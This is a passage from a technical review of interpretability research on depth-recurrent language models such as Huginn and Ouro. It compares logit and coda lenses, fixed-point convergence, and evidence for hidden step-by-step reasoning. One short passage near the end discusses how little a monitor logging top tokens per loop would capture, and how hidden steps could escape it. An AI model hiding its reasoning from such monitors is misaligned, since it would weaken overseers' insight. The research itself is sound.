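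Results from a small independent project agree. Von Busch (2026) built the same coda-based lens before learning of Lu and colleagues' work, during a 30-hour research sprint described in BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*. The coda lens gave interpretable tokens where the plain logit lens did not, and its top tokens became much more probable at the last core layer. When Huginn computed 732 + 359, for example, the coda lens on R4 gave "0" as the third digit until iteration 22 and the correct "9" from iteration 23 onwards. These results add only a little evidence, because one person inspected a handful of prompts by eye.

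The other half of the explanation, that R4 also has to serve the next iteration, explains less. The state at the end of each Ouro loop also goes to both the next loop and the output head, yet Wang and Reid find that the logit lens works better there than anywhere else in the loop. So having two destinations does not in itself make a state hard to decode. Decodability depends on whether training connected the state to the decoder in question, as per-loop supervision did in Ouro. During Huginn's training, the coda always came between R4 and the head.

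This simpler account explains the R4 results under both lenses and why the coda lens decodes no numbers from R1 and R2. It does not explain why the logit lens decodes numbers from R1, R2 and R3, because training never connected those layers to the output head either.

R3 fits this explanation even less well, because by iteration 16 both lenses decode it to numbers. Its state may lie partway between the two formats. Since R4 adds an update to the state it receives from R3, some of R3's state remains in R4's output, and the coda may be able to use that part.

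### Each layer settles at its own point

The repeating pattern in the ranks follows from a property of the recurrence. Suppose that after enough iterations the core returns the same state it received. Mathematicians call such a state a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues prove that every layer in the core must then have settled too, each at a point of its own. With $a_1$ to $a_4$ for the settled outputs of R1 to R4, and $e$ for the encoded prompt,

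$$a_1 = R_1(a_4, e), \qquad a_2 = R_2(a_1), \qquad a_3 = R_3(a_2), \qquad a_4 = R_4(a_3)$$

where $R_1$ includes the matrix that merges the old state with the prompt. The proof is short. The prompt is the same at every iteration, so if $a_4$ comes back unchanged, R1 receives the same input as before and returns the same output, and so on around the core. But nothing forces $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$ to be equal. The state can keep moving between four different places while each layer, taken separately, no longer changes.

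To see whether real models do this, Blayney and colleagues ran looped models for 128 iterations on 256 grade-school maths problems. At each iteration, they measured the distance between each layer's state and its state at iteration 128. The distances shrank quickly in Huginn, whereas Ouro's states kept drifting.

Geiping and colleagues had noticed exceptions in Huginn, including states that keep orbiting when the prompt calls for numerical reasoning, so states might have settled less often on arithmetic. Blayney and colleagues therefore classified every token in the GSM8K test set and found that only about 0.02% failed to settle, or 0.14% with a long system prompt that gave the model a persona. They chose the classification thresholds by inspecting trajectories by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on that choice, but the exceptions stayed rare across the settings they tried.

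Tokens take different numbers of iterations to settle. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a much smaller model on Huginn's design, with a mean of eight iterations. Its predictions for the median token stopped changing by the sixth iteration, but those for about 10% of tokens were still changing at the eighth.

Blayney and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on the states of each of Huginn's unrolled layers to pick the right answers to multiple-choice science questions. These classifiers learn their own coordinates, so they don't depend on the output head. Their accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first ten iterations and then levelled off. The 16 iterations in Lu and colleagues' experiment therefore probably include both the approach to the cycle and its first few repetitions.

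The cycle produces jumps in rank when a single lens decodes all four points. The earlier toy model, with unembedding vectors "6" = (1, 0), "7" = (0, 1) and "the" = (−1, −1), can reproduce the main pattern. Let R1, R2 and R3 leave the state at (3, 1), which the output head decodes as "6". Let R4 turn the state by half a circle, to (−3, −1). Both the coda and the merging matrix before R1 turn it back again. The ranks of "6" are then:

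| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Rank of "6" under the logit lens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank of "6" under the coda lens | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Over several iterations, the logit lens gives the ranks 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 3, while the coda lens gives 3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3, 1. The model represents a 6 the whole time, so the changes in rank don't mean that it loses the number and recomputes it at every iteration.

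Huginn's merging matrix can turn the state in this way. Blayney and colleagues report that the part acting on the previous state has a spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) of 0.24. A matrix that passed the state along unchanged would have a spectral radius of 1. But a matrix that only shrank the state could also have a spectral radius of 0.24, so this result is compatible with a change of coordinates but doesn't prove one.

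The toy model also does not rule out that R4 really loses information. If R4's state at the last position no longer held a number, the coda could still read it from earlier positions. Training a tuned lens or a simple classifier on R4's states alone would help separate these possibilities, because neither can read other positions.

The useful comparison is between runs of the same layer in different iterations. If "7" rises from rank 500 at R3 in iteration 4 to rank 5 at R3 in iteration 6, something in the state has probably changed. The same rise between R4 and R1 in the next iteration may reflect only the change of layer.

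### Wang and Reid find the opposite order

In September 2026 Wang and Reid published figures that seem to contradict Lu and colleagues. Like Lu and colleagues, they ran Huginn for 16 iterations and applied the logit lens directly. From the fourth iteration on, the lens's top token matched the actual next token at 15–25% of positions in every core layer. The lens gave that token an average probability between 0.02 and 0.045, which peaked in each iteration at the last core layer, R4, where Lu and colleagues found almost no numbers.

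Both studies agree that the coda greatly changes how readily the output head can decode the state. Even in Wang and Reid's data, the logit lens decodes R4 poorly compared with the coda. The average probability rises from at most 0.045 in the core to 0.47 inside the coda, and the share of correct top tokens rises to 63%. The studies disagree about whether the logit lens decodes R4 slightly better than R1, R2 and R3 or far worse.

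Some of this could come from the choice of text. Lu and colleagues decoded one position per question, where the next token begins the answer to a sum. Wang and Reid decoded every position in eight chat prompts and in the model's replies of up to 128 tokens. One prompt asks what the largest land animal eats, and another asks for a description of a big match that doesn't name the sport. In one reply, after Huginn wrote that a stadium was "pulsating with the", the logit lens gave "excitement" a probability of 0.06. Few tokens in such text are digits. R4's states might decode fairly well to ordinary words and hardly at all to numbers, which would make both studies right about their own material, but neither study tests this.

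The measures differ too. An average rank depends mostly on the worst cases, whereas the share of correct top tokens ignores how bad the misses are. Consider two imaginary layers:

| | Rank of the correct token | Average rank | Correct top tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer A | 1 in a fifth of cases, 30,000 in the rest | about 24,000 | 20% |
| Layer B | always 5 | 5 | 0% |

Layer B scores far better than layer A on Lu and colleagues' measure but far worse on Wang and Reid's. Lu and colleagues' own examples show that the choice of measure matters. After iteration 16, the logit lens ranks the wrong token first for all three questions at all four core layers. R3 and R4 would therefore tie at zero on the share of correct top tokens, although R3's lists are full of digits and R4's have none.

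Wang and Reid's figures also suggest that the logit lens gives the right token a low probability even when it ranks that token first. If the top token is right at 20% of positions and the right token's average probability over all positions is 0.03, then its average probability is at most 0.15 at the positions where the lens is correct. This is consistent with many tokens having similar scores, so that small changes could reorder the top tokens.

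Normalisation is a less likely cause, but it could affect R4 alone. Huginn applies the same normalisation, with the same learned scale, at the end of every iteration and between the coda and the output head. A lens applied to R4's raw output normalises once. If one study had instead recorded the state after the end-of-iteration normalisation, its lens would have applied the learned scale twice, and only for R4. Lu and colleagues' formula for the coda lens includes the end-of-iteration normalisation, which suggests that they recorded the state before it. Wang and Reid attach their recorder to individual layers, which should also capture the raw output.

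Wang and Reid's description of layer 66 doesn't match their layer numbering. Counting from zero, their formula gives R4 the numbers 5, 9, 13 and so on up to 65, and the two coda layers 66 and 67. They describe 66 as the final coda state, which goes to the output head, but by their formula it is the output of the first of the two coda layers. The wording may be loose, since 66 is the last layer from which they fitted a Jacobian lens.

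If the layer numbering were off by one, the layer Wang and Reid call the last core layer would be either R3 or the next iteration's R1, depending on the direction of the error. Lu and colleagues found more numbers at both of those layers than at R4, so the disagreement over which layer is best would disappear. Wang and Reid's check that the last recorded state reproduces the model's logits makes an off-by-one error less likely. Such an error also could not explain every difference between the two sets of results, because Wang and Reid report that every core layer from the fourth iteration on, whatever its label, reaches at least 15%.

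Blayney and colleagues report a third set of logit-lens results, on multiple-choice science questions. They summed the lens's log-probabilities for the tokens of each possible answer and picked the answer with the highest total. Across their looped models, accuracy broadly rose towards the end of the repeated layers. This weakly supports Wang and Reid's order, but the test is much easier because the correct answer only has to score above three alternatives, rather than above the rest of the vocabulary.

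The coda's layers add their updates to the state they receive, so part of R4's output reaches the head directly, without passing through the coda's attention or feed-forward parts. This is another reason to expect R4 to decode well. For the logit lens to fail on numbers as badly as Lu and colleagues found, the coda's updates must almost completely outweigh the part of R4's output that reaches the head directly when the next token is a digit.

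Wang and Reid's explanation for the weak but widespread success of the logit lens on Huginn cannot be quite right as it stands. They argue that training with random iteration counts gave the output head states from every depth, which pushed all of them towards a decodable form. But the head only received R4's output after the coda had processed it, so random stopping points put no direct pressure on R1, R2 or R3 to suit either lens.

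Another possible cause is that Huginn uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens. A state close to the encoded prompt might keep some of the embedding coordinates, which would let the output head partly decode it. R1 comes straight after re-injection, so this effect should be strongest there and fade towards R4. Lu and colleagues' lists do not show this pattern, because the logit lens finds more numbers at R3 than at R1, and then none at R4.

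Both groups have released code, so a direct comparison would take little work. One could record the raw states of all four core layers on Lu and colleagues' 100 questions and on Wang and Reid's eight prompts, then compute both the average rank and the share of correct top tokens for each layer. Splitting the chat positions into digits and other tokens would show whether R4 decodes especially poorly on numbers. If R4 still came out best on the chat prompts and worst on the arithmetic questions, that would mean the logit lens's ordering of Huginn's layers depends on the text being generated.

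## Whether intermediate results appear before final answers

Because Huginn's core layers decode so differently from one another, anyone looking for intermediate results has to follow one layer through one suitable lens. Lu and colleagues followed R3 through the logit lens and R4 through the coda lens. On problems such as (2×3)+1, they tracked the ranks of the intermediate result, "6", and the final result, "7", over 16 iterations. If Huginn computes the product before adding 1, "6" should climb towards rank 1 before "7" does.

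They saw no such delay and concluded that Huginn shows little evidence of a latent chain of thought. But most of the rise they measured probably comes from the model working out that the answer is a digit. How the digits compare with each other after that is less clear, and they did not explain a change in which digit leads.

### How 2,000 problems became 67

The problems come from a 2,000-problem test set first used with GPT-3. Each problem has three one-digit numbers and two operations, and Huginn answers only 19% of them correctly. Lu and colleagues kept the 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. The results had to be single digits because a lens ranks individual tokens, so a result like 34 has no single rank. They had to be different because equal results would have produced the same curve.

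For this test they also rewrote the four worked examples in the prompt so that every answer was a single digit: (5+1)+1 = 7, (2+5)−1 = 6, (6−4)+5 = 7 and (2+4)−1 = 5. The prompt therefore suggests a digit, particularly 5, 6 or 7, before the model has calculated anything. For (2×3)+1, the intermediate result, 6, and the final result, 7, are both among the suggested answers.

A rough count suggests that some of the 67 correct answers were lucky guesses. If the test set's numbers and operations are evenly distributed, about 330 to 370 of its questions have intermediate and final results that are different single digits. Huginn would then have answered only about a fifth of these easy questions correctly. Answering "6" every time would get about a tenth of them right, so lucky guesses could make up around half of the 67. A lucky guess involves no calculation for a lens to find, and the final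 token tends to be ahead from early on because it was the model's default answer.

Keeping only correct answers also discards useful evidence. A model that computed the product and then stopped too soon would answer "6" to (2×3)+1. If Huginn answered "6" more often on this problem than on other problems whose answer is 7, that would suggest it computes the product.

### What each account predicts

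The ranks in this table are hypothetical. They show how "6" and "7" might move for (2×3)+1 under each of the three accounts of what the iterations do:

| Account | Token | Iteration 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered steps | "6" | 2,000 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | "7" | 2,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual refinement | "6" | 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| | "7" | 2,000 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
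| Parallel computation | "6" | 2,000 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| | "7" | 2,000 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

If the model works in ordered steps, "7" ranks low among the decoded tokens until the model adds the 1. If the model instead refines a rough guess, perhaps 8, "7" gradually replaces that guess. "6" also rises because it is close to the right answer, but it never ranks first.

If the model computes in parallel, it doesn't need a 6, so "6" should rank about as well as any other wrong digit. The "7" ranks above the other digits once the model combines several partial results, for example that the answer is odd and that it lies between 6 and 8. Earlier work gives this account some support for arithmetic. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which tests language models for hidden intermediate values, cites work in which arithmetic came from a "bag of heuristics", a set of rough rules that each favour some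 answers over others.

Tracking only two tokens does not distinguish refinement from parallel computation, because the curves for "7" are so similar under the two accounts. Lu and colleagues' test can therefore provide evidence for or against ordered steps, but a negative result does not rule out either of the other accounts. Also tracking "8", as a possible early guess, and an unrelated digit such as "4" would help to distinguish between them.

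### Both digits climb together

Under both lenses, the average ranks of the intermediate and final results improved quickly over the first few iterations. The final result consistently ranked better than the intermediate one, with no sign that it appeared later. Lu and colleagues also found no delay at the other core layers under either lens.

They argued earlier in the paper that a smooth approach to the answer would be strong evidence against a latent chain of thought. They saw jumps instead, but these come from comparing different core layers. Within one layer, refinement would look roughly like an early climb with the final answer ahead.

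The other accounts would also produce this pattern, at least at first. In the sample lists for R4 under the coda lens, digits are absent from the top five after iteration 1 but fill it by iteration 8. Once the model is predicting a digit, "6" and "7" will both rank around tenth or better, whatever the sum. The climb from the thousands to the top ten therefore reflects the format of the answer, and the arithmetic can show up only in the order of the digits after that.

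The last position may need those early iterations to collect information from the prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues gave several looped models prompts that stated the answer to a question, then measured how much the last token attended to that answer. At the first iteration, Huginn's last token attended to the answer no more than if its attention were spread evenly over the prompt. Its attention to the answer then grew gradually to about twice that level. If arithmetic prompts work similarly, the model can predict that the next token is a digit before it has gathered the numbers it needs to choose one.

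Lu and colleagues used the word "the" as a control, but almost any digit should outrank "the" in an arithmetic prompt, so this control can't show whether a digit ranks highly because of the prompt's format or because the model calculated it. A better control would be a digit that is neither the intermediate nor the final result. If "4" rose in rank as fast and as far as "6" on (2×3)+1, the rise of "6" would not be evidence that the model had multiplied 2 by 3.

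For the same reason, a latent chain of thought would probably produce a smaller delay than the one Lu and colleagues looked for. A model that reasons in steps can still determine early that the answer is a digit. Its "7" would then climb to perhaps rank 6 along with the other digits, instead of staying at rank 1,500. "6" would rank first while the model computed the product, and "7" would overtake it when the model added the 1. Evidence of step-by-step reasoning would therefore be two tokens already near the top swapping ranks.

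### The reversal near iteration 6

Lu and colleagues report that, for most examples, the intermediate and final tokens reversed their rank order at around iteration 6. They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, and leave this to future work.

At first sight this contradicts their statement that the final token was consistently ahead. Both can be true if the final token led in the averages while the order changed in individual questions. Suppose that at iteration 6 the ranks were as follows (the numbers are invented):

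| | Rank of intermediate result | Rank of final result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 questions | 2 | 3 |
| 27 questions | 50 | 1 |
| Average over all 67 | 21.3 | 2.2 |

The intermediate result ranks above the final result in 40 of the 67 questions, but the final result has a far better average rank because the intermediate result ranks 50th in the other 27. Medians, or a count of which token ranks higher in each question, would not be skewed by those 27 cases.

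Lu and colleagues do not say which token overtakes the other, but they selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, so the final result must be at rank 1 under the coda lens on R4 after the last iteration. If the two tokens cross only once, the intermediate result ranked higher before iteration 6 and the final result ranked higher afterward, which is the order expected from a latent chain of thought. If the final result ranked higher at the start, the tokens must cross at least twice, with the intermediate result ranking higher in between.

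A reader's online notes on the paper by Lu and colleagues describe the intermediate token leading briefly in some examples. The average ranks fit a brief lead slightly better than a lead throughout the first five iterations. If the intermediate token had led throughout those iterations in most questions, the final token could have had the better average rank only if a few very poor ranks had distorted the averages at all five. A brief lead requires such distortion only around iteration 6.

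A brief lead would be harder to interpret as a chain of steps, because the model would have favoured the right answer first, then the intermediate result, then the right answer again. It might have produced 7 as an early guess and then checked it by doing the calculation, which is close to what Lu and colleagues suggest. But two digits with almost equal scores can also swap places without reflecting a step in the calculation, and at iteration 6 Huginn's top choice is still changing for many tokens. In Olszowiec and colleagues' tests with 16 iterations, the model had settled on its final choice at the first iteration for only 33% of answer tokens. That share did not reach 90% until iterations 8 to 11.

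Pairs of matched problems could distinguish these explanations. For example, (2×3)+1 and (2×4)−1 both equal 7, but the intermediate result is 6 in the first and 8 in the second. Both intermediate results are one away from the answer, and neither appears in the question. If "6" overtook "7" near iteration 6 only in the first problem, and "8" did so only in the second, a general preference for certain digits could not explain it, and the model would almost certainly be computing the product. If "6" and "8" behaved the same way in both problems, the reversal would probably be unrelated to intermediate results.

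### Steps that the test could miss

Using a logit lens on Huginn, Lu and colleagues found that the token for the intermediate value climbed, but they did not find the order that would distinguish it from any other plausible digit. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* overstates this result when it says that the lens shows no intermediate values.

Even a clear negative result on these problems would not rule out ordered steps on other problems. Small sums are easy to read through a lens because each result is one token, but a model is also most likely to recall them or solve them in one step. A calculation such as (47×8)−29 is more likely to require stages, but its results take several digits to write, and Huginn would probably get it wrong, since it fails on four-fifths of the one-digit problems. It is hard to find problems that Huginn can solve, that need several steps, and whose intermediate results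 are single tokens.

The steps might also be too quick to show up in Lu and colleagues' curves, which have only one point per iteration of four layers. Huginn might compute the product and the sum within a single iteration, or within two neighbouring ones. When Wang and Reid gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", they could decode "Tokyo" by the second or third iteration, though that question also has an unstated intermediate result, Japan. If Huginn can complete two stages of factual recall that fast, the delay between "6" and "7" might be only an iteration or so, and lucky guesses among the 67 questions would shrink it further in the averages.

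Averaged curves can still show the order of steps when the timing varies between questions. Suppose "6" took the lead at iteration 2 in some questions and at iteration 5 in others, but always before "7" caught up. On average, "6" would still rank better than "7" during the early iterations, though the curves would show the order more gradually. Averaging hides ordered steps if only a minority of questions involve them, or if a few extreme ranks dominate the average, as in the example above.

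The test also covers only the last token position, but models can work out intermediate results at earlier positions. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* notes that in earlier studies of models reasoning without writing out intermediate steps, classifiers trained on the last token's hidden states rarely detected those steps.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out a latent chain of thought, which could be "more subtle or distributed" than their tools can detect. They recommend activation patching, in which a researcher copies a hidden state from one run into another to see how the output changes. Their negative result is still some evidence against a latent chain of thought, because lenses can find intermediate results in other models. For instance, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* reports intermediate states in CODI on tasks with two or three steps.

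### Word problems with and without written reasoning

Lu and colleagues also looked for indirect signs of hidden reasoning in Huginn's scores on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. If the iterations can replace written working, then a model that may not write anything down should do better when it runs for longer. They told Huginn to return only the final answer and gave it eight worked examples that did the same. The last row below converts their percentages into numbers of problems, out of 1,319 in the test set:

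| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 3.11% | 4.47% | 4.78% | 4.93% | 4.70% | 4.93% | 4.62% |
| Problems solved | 41 | 59 | 63 | 65 | 62 | 65 | 61 |

The model answered 24 more problems correctly with 32 iterations than with 4. From 8 iterations on, the scores differ by at most six problems, a difference chance could easily produce. Some of the correct answers may also be lucky guesses, since many word problems have small whole numbers as answers.

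With written reasoning, Huginn scored 24.87% under strict scoring, which requires the answer in a set format, and 38.13% under flexible scoring, which accepts a number in other formats. Without written reasoning, the two methods gave identical scores. Huginn's accuracy with written reasoning was therefore at least five times the accuracy it reached without it at any number of iterations.

The low score is good evidence that Huginn's iterations can't replace a written solution on problems like these. It is much weaker evidence that the iterations contain no ordered steps. A model could reliably carry out two steps in its hidden states and still fail nearly every problem that needs four. It could also misunderstand the story or choose the wrong operation before any arithmetic starts. A high score would have been ambiguous too, because refinement or parallel computation could produce correct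 answers without ordered steps.

The comparison also involves unequal amounts of computation. A model that writes a 100-token solution runs all its iterations 100 times and can look back at every intermediate result it has written, while a model that answers at once runs them only for the few tokens of the answer. The flat scores above 32 iterations add little evidence, because Huginn's states mostly settle into a repeating cycle well before iteration 32. Running 256 iterations therefore mostly repeats the cycle instead of adding room for further steps.

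Extra iterations do help when Huginn can write out its reasoning, as its developers' GSM8K scores showed. The iterations seem to improve each written step without replacing the steps. Similarly, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a study of a looped model for programming, found that looping and written reasoning together raised scores on reasoning-heavy benchmarks by more than the sum of their separate gains. The paper attributes this to the text dividing the problem into steps while the loop refines the representation behind each step. The scores don't test that explanation directly, but they suggest that iterations and written reasoning serve different functions. If so, the failure of iterations alone to match written reasoning is weak evidence against a latent chain of thought.

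### When the decoded answer changes from wrong to right

A short student project by von Busch (2026) for a BlueDot Impact AI safety course reached a more hopeful conclusion about Huginn. It found that decoded answers sometimes changed from incorrect to correct over the iterations, though it didn't repeat the 67-question test or track intermediate results.

The clearest case is the sum 732 + 359 = 1091, where the decoded third digit changed from "0" to "9" at iteration 23. The probability of "9" then kept rising until the last of the 32 iterations. Von Busch points out that a run with 16 iterations would have produced "0" and therefore an incorrect sum.

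This shows that late iterations can matter, but it fits refinement at least as well as ordered steps. To get the third digit of 1091 by hand, someone would add the tens digits 3 and 5 to get 8, then add the 1 carried over from 2 + 9 to get 9. If Huginn worked that way and the lens could decode it, "8" should lead before "9" does. Instead, the lead passed directly from "0" to "9". No step in the usual method produces the "0". It might be a poor guess that the model later corrected, or a repetition of the digit it had just written. The model might also have worked out the carry in a form the lens can't decode and replaced its guess when it finished.

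von Busch's other examples are similarly open. One is a logic puzzle that states that each dog is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous, and that Elf is a dog, and then asks whether Elf is herbivorous. BlueDot Impact's write-up shows the probabilities settling on the correct answer, "False", over 16 iterations. It does not report that "carnivore", the link between the two premises, surfaced on the way. In a word problem about a bakery that sold 13 cakes and then 47, the lens decoded the word "adding". That is a sensible description of the task, but it names the operation and gives no intermediate result.

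Larger studies confirm that Huginn's preferred token often changes. Olszowiec and colleagues counted 1.4 to 1.7 changes per token across their datasets, far more than in the other seven looped models they tested. On arithmetic, the count rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three. Longer sums might involve more steps, such as carries, or they might only make the model's first guess less certain. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the count barely changed between the easiest and hardest levels. Averages this low make it unlikely that each intermediate result in a long chain reaches rank 1 in turn, although a short calculation would need only one extra change.

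The changes do not always lead to the right answer, either. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, compared Huginn's choices after iterations 4 and 32 on 128 multiple-choice questions from each of two benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge:

| Change in the answer | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong to right | 24 | 23 |
| Right to wrong | 7 | 27 |
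| One wrong answer to another | 30 | 51 |
| No change | 67 | 27 |

On MMLU, the corrections clearly outnumber the new mistakes. On ARC-Challenge they do not, but many of those changes may be noise, because Huginn's final accuracy there was only 21% with this way of scoring, below the 25% expected from guessing. On both benchmarks, most of the changed answers ended up wrong. Between iterations 16 and 32, around the point where von Busch's "0" became a "9", Huginn changed its answer to 20 of the MMLU questions, and only four of the new answers were right, a smaller share than from iteration 4. On ARC-Challenge, the share rose from 23 of 101 changed answers to 9 of 29.

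## What each iteration predicts in Ouro and other looped models

At the end of each Ouro loop, the logit lens involves no approximation, because per-loop supervision trained the output head on exactly those states.

The reading is exact only for what Ouro would output if it stopped at that iteration. It can miss an intermediate result that has little effect on the next token.

### Loop ends and the layers between them

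Wang and Reid applied the logit lens to every layer of Ouro-2.6B, using the same eight chat prompts as for Huginn. At the ends of loops, the top token matched the actual next token at 64–71% of positions. These figures are probably well below 100% because they include positions in the prompt, where the next token is whatever the user wrote. Inside the loops, the top token matched at only 1–7% of positions. The match rate was also low in the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer transformer, at most 9% between layers 8 and 40.

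On Wikipedia text, they compared each loop's prediction with the one after loop 4, and also recorded the exit gate's probabilities:

| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same top token as the final output | about 60% | in between | 92% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the final output (nats) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exit gate's average probability of stopping | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

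Loop 4 therefore changes the top token at only about 8% of positions. But one layer before the end of loop 4, the logit lens agrees with the final output at only 71% of positions, with a divergence of 0.8 nats. This state decodes less well than the state at the end of loop 3, even though it comes 47 layers later. How well a state decodes depends more on whether training applied the head at that point than on how much computation the model has done.

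Blayney and colleagues saw the same effect when they used the logit lens on Ouro-1.4B to choose answers to multiple-choice science questions. Within each of the later loops, the lens's accuracy starts high, falls, and rises again towards the end.

It starts high because the state comes directly from the end of the previous loop, where the head can decode it. The early layers of the new loop then move the state out of vocabulary coordinates, which Blayney and colleagues call "detokenization", and the last layers bring it back. They connect this to Ouro's lack of a coda, since without one the repeated layers must convert the state back to vocabulary coordinates in every loop.

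Suppose Ouro already predicts "7" for (2×3)+1 at the end of loop 1. The rank of "7", plotted over all the unrolled layers, could then worsen and recover three times, once in each remaining loop, even if the model never lost the answer. Blayney and colleagues' trained classifiers support this reading because their accuracy broadly peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens does badly. But each classifier used an average over all the tokens of the question and a proposed answer, so the information may not have been at the last position.

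### When the top token stops changing

Olszowiec and colleagues measured how soon predictions become final in eight looped models. Four are the base and Thinking versions of Ouro in both sizes. The others are Huginn, Parcae-1.3B (which also re-injects the prompt), Rec-OLMo (an OLMo-2 model converted to recurrent depth) and LoopUS-1.7B (a similar conversion of Qwen3-1.7B).

Each model first wrote answers to up to 300 prompts from each of several sets, including competition mathematics, arithmetic, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Olszowiec and colleagues then ran each prompt and answer through the model again and recorded the top predicted token at the end of every iteration. A token's *decision iteration* is the first iteration from which its top prediction stays the same. If the top predictions over six iterations were "8", "7", "6", "7", "7", "7", the decision iteration would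 be 4, even though "7" first appeared at iteration 2.

They analysed prompt tokens and answer tokens separately. Prompt tokens test whether an iteration predicts text correctly, because someone else wrote them. Answer tokens are the model's own output, so they show how early the model arrives at its final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

| Model | Layers run by the end of iteration 1 | Answer tokens fixed at iteration 1 | When about 90% are fixed |
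| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro (four models) | 24 or 48 | 76–89% | iteration 2 or 3 on most prompt sets |
| Parcae-1.3B | 24 | 76–89% | iteration 2 or 3 on most prompt sets |
| Rec-OLMo | 14 | 76–89% | iteration 2 or 3 on most prompt sets |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 28 | 33% | iteration 2 (96%) |
| Huginn | 8 | 33% | iterations 8 to 11 of 16 |

The 76–89% range covers the first six models together. It may slightly understate how early Ouro's predictions settle within its normal four loops, because Olszowiec and colleagues ran it for six, and a prediction that changes in the two extra loops counts as settling later.

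Huginn is less unusual if one counts layers instead of iterations. By iterations 8 to 11 it has executed 36 to 48 layers, including its prelude and coda, while Ouro-2.6B executes 48 in its first loop. Layer counts can't fully explain the difference between models, since Rec-OLMo reaches most of its final predictions after only 14 layers. Rec-OLMo may need fewer layers because they come from a model that already worked without looping.

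The models' predictions keep changing after the top token is final. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73–88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the decision iteration, and the top token's lead kept growing. The hidden state can keep changing too. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones, and only 10–19% of tokens in Ouro-1.4B met this standard.

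### Most tokens in an answer are easy

The model may still be reasoning after the first iteration despite these figures, because most tokens in a written answer need no reasoning. For example, the solution "2 × 3 = 6, and 6 + 1 = 7" has 12 tokens if each number, word and symbol counts as one. Only the first "6" and the "7" require arithmetic. The second "6" is a copy, and the equals signs are easy to predict. A model could settle on the other ten tokens, or 83%, at iteration 1 and still need all its later iterations for the two calculations. An average over all tokens can't distinguish this model from one that does everything in the first iteration.

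For the same reason, the figures do not mean that a model could write equally good answers with one iteration. A single wrong number can ruin a solution even if every other token is right. The measurements also used text that the models had written with all their iterations, so each early prediction could build on results already in that text. When Liu and colleagues scored the first iteration on its own, its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks was 4.0 to 23.7 points below the last iteration's, depending on the model.

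If the top token is fixed early, no other token ranked first at the end of a later iteration. For most of an Ouro answer, a monitor that logged the top token after every loop would therefore record the same token up to four times. The model was about to output that token anyway, so the log would add little to the visible text.

The model could still have taken hidden steps, since a short calculation can fit inside Ouro's first loop. The later loops could also prepare information that attention makes available at later token positions.

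If the iterations carried out the steps of a solution, predictions might take longer to settle on harder problems. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no such effect on the MATH benchmark. The number of times the top token changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels. But these models write out their solutions, so a harder problem may take more tokens without making each one much harder to predict.

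Difficulty matters more when the model has to answer immediately. Wang and Reid asked Ouro-2.6B for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and "Paris" was the top token from the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, the loop-end state decoded to "eighty" from loop 2 onwards, before the full answer had settled. This looks more like an intermediate result than anything in the averages, but "eighty" is not a step in the usual method, which adds 7 and 8 to get 15 and carries the 1. It could be a rough estimate of 85, which would fit gradual refinement.

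Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, controlled the difficulty directly. They trained small models, with four layers and up to six loops, to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations, without writing out intermediate steps. The models' predictions stayed uncertain for more loops when the expressions had more operations.

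How early the answers appeared also depended on the training loss. Popescu and colleagues trained models with the same task and architecture but different loss weights. Some had equal weight on the predictions of all six loops, and others had weights that favour early loops (0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17). When every expression got the same number of loops, the equally weighted models needed 4.5 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy, and the others needed 2.5. So an early answer in Ouro may partly reflect a loss that rewards correct answers at every loop, including the earliest, and a model with different loss weights might spread the same work over more loops.

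### Later loops can predict the prompt less well

Olszowiec and colleagues found that the base Ouro models predicted prompt tokens best after loop 3 or 4 and got worse in the two loops beyond those used in training. For Ouro-1.4B, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, with 95% of the gain by iterations 8 to 10, and did not decline afterwards.

The Ouro-Thinking models predicted prompts best after loop 1 or 2 on most datasets, then got steadily worse. After the last loop, the loss was 5% higher than after loop 1 in the smaller model and 22% higher in the larger one. In the smaller model, later loops made a correct first prediction wrong for 9.1% of tokens and corrected a wrong one for 7.0%. Both models also became more overconfident, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy growing from 13–14 points to 18–21.

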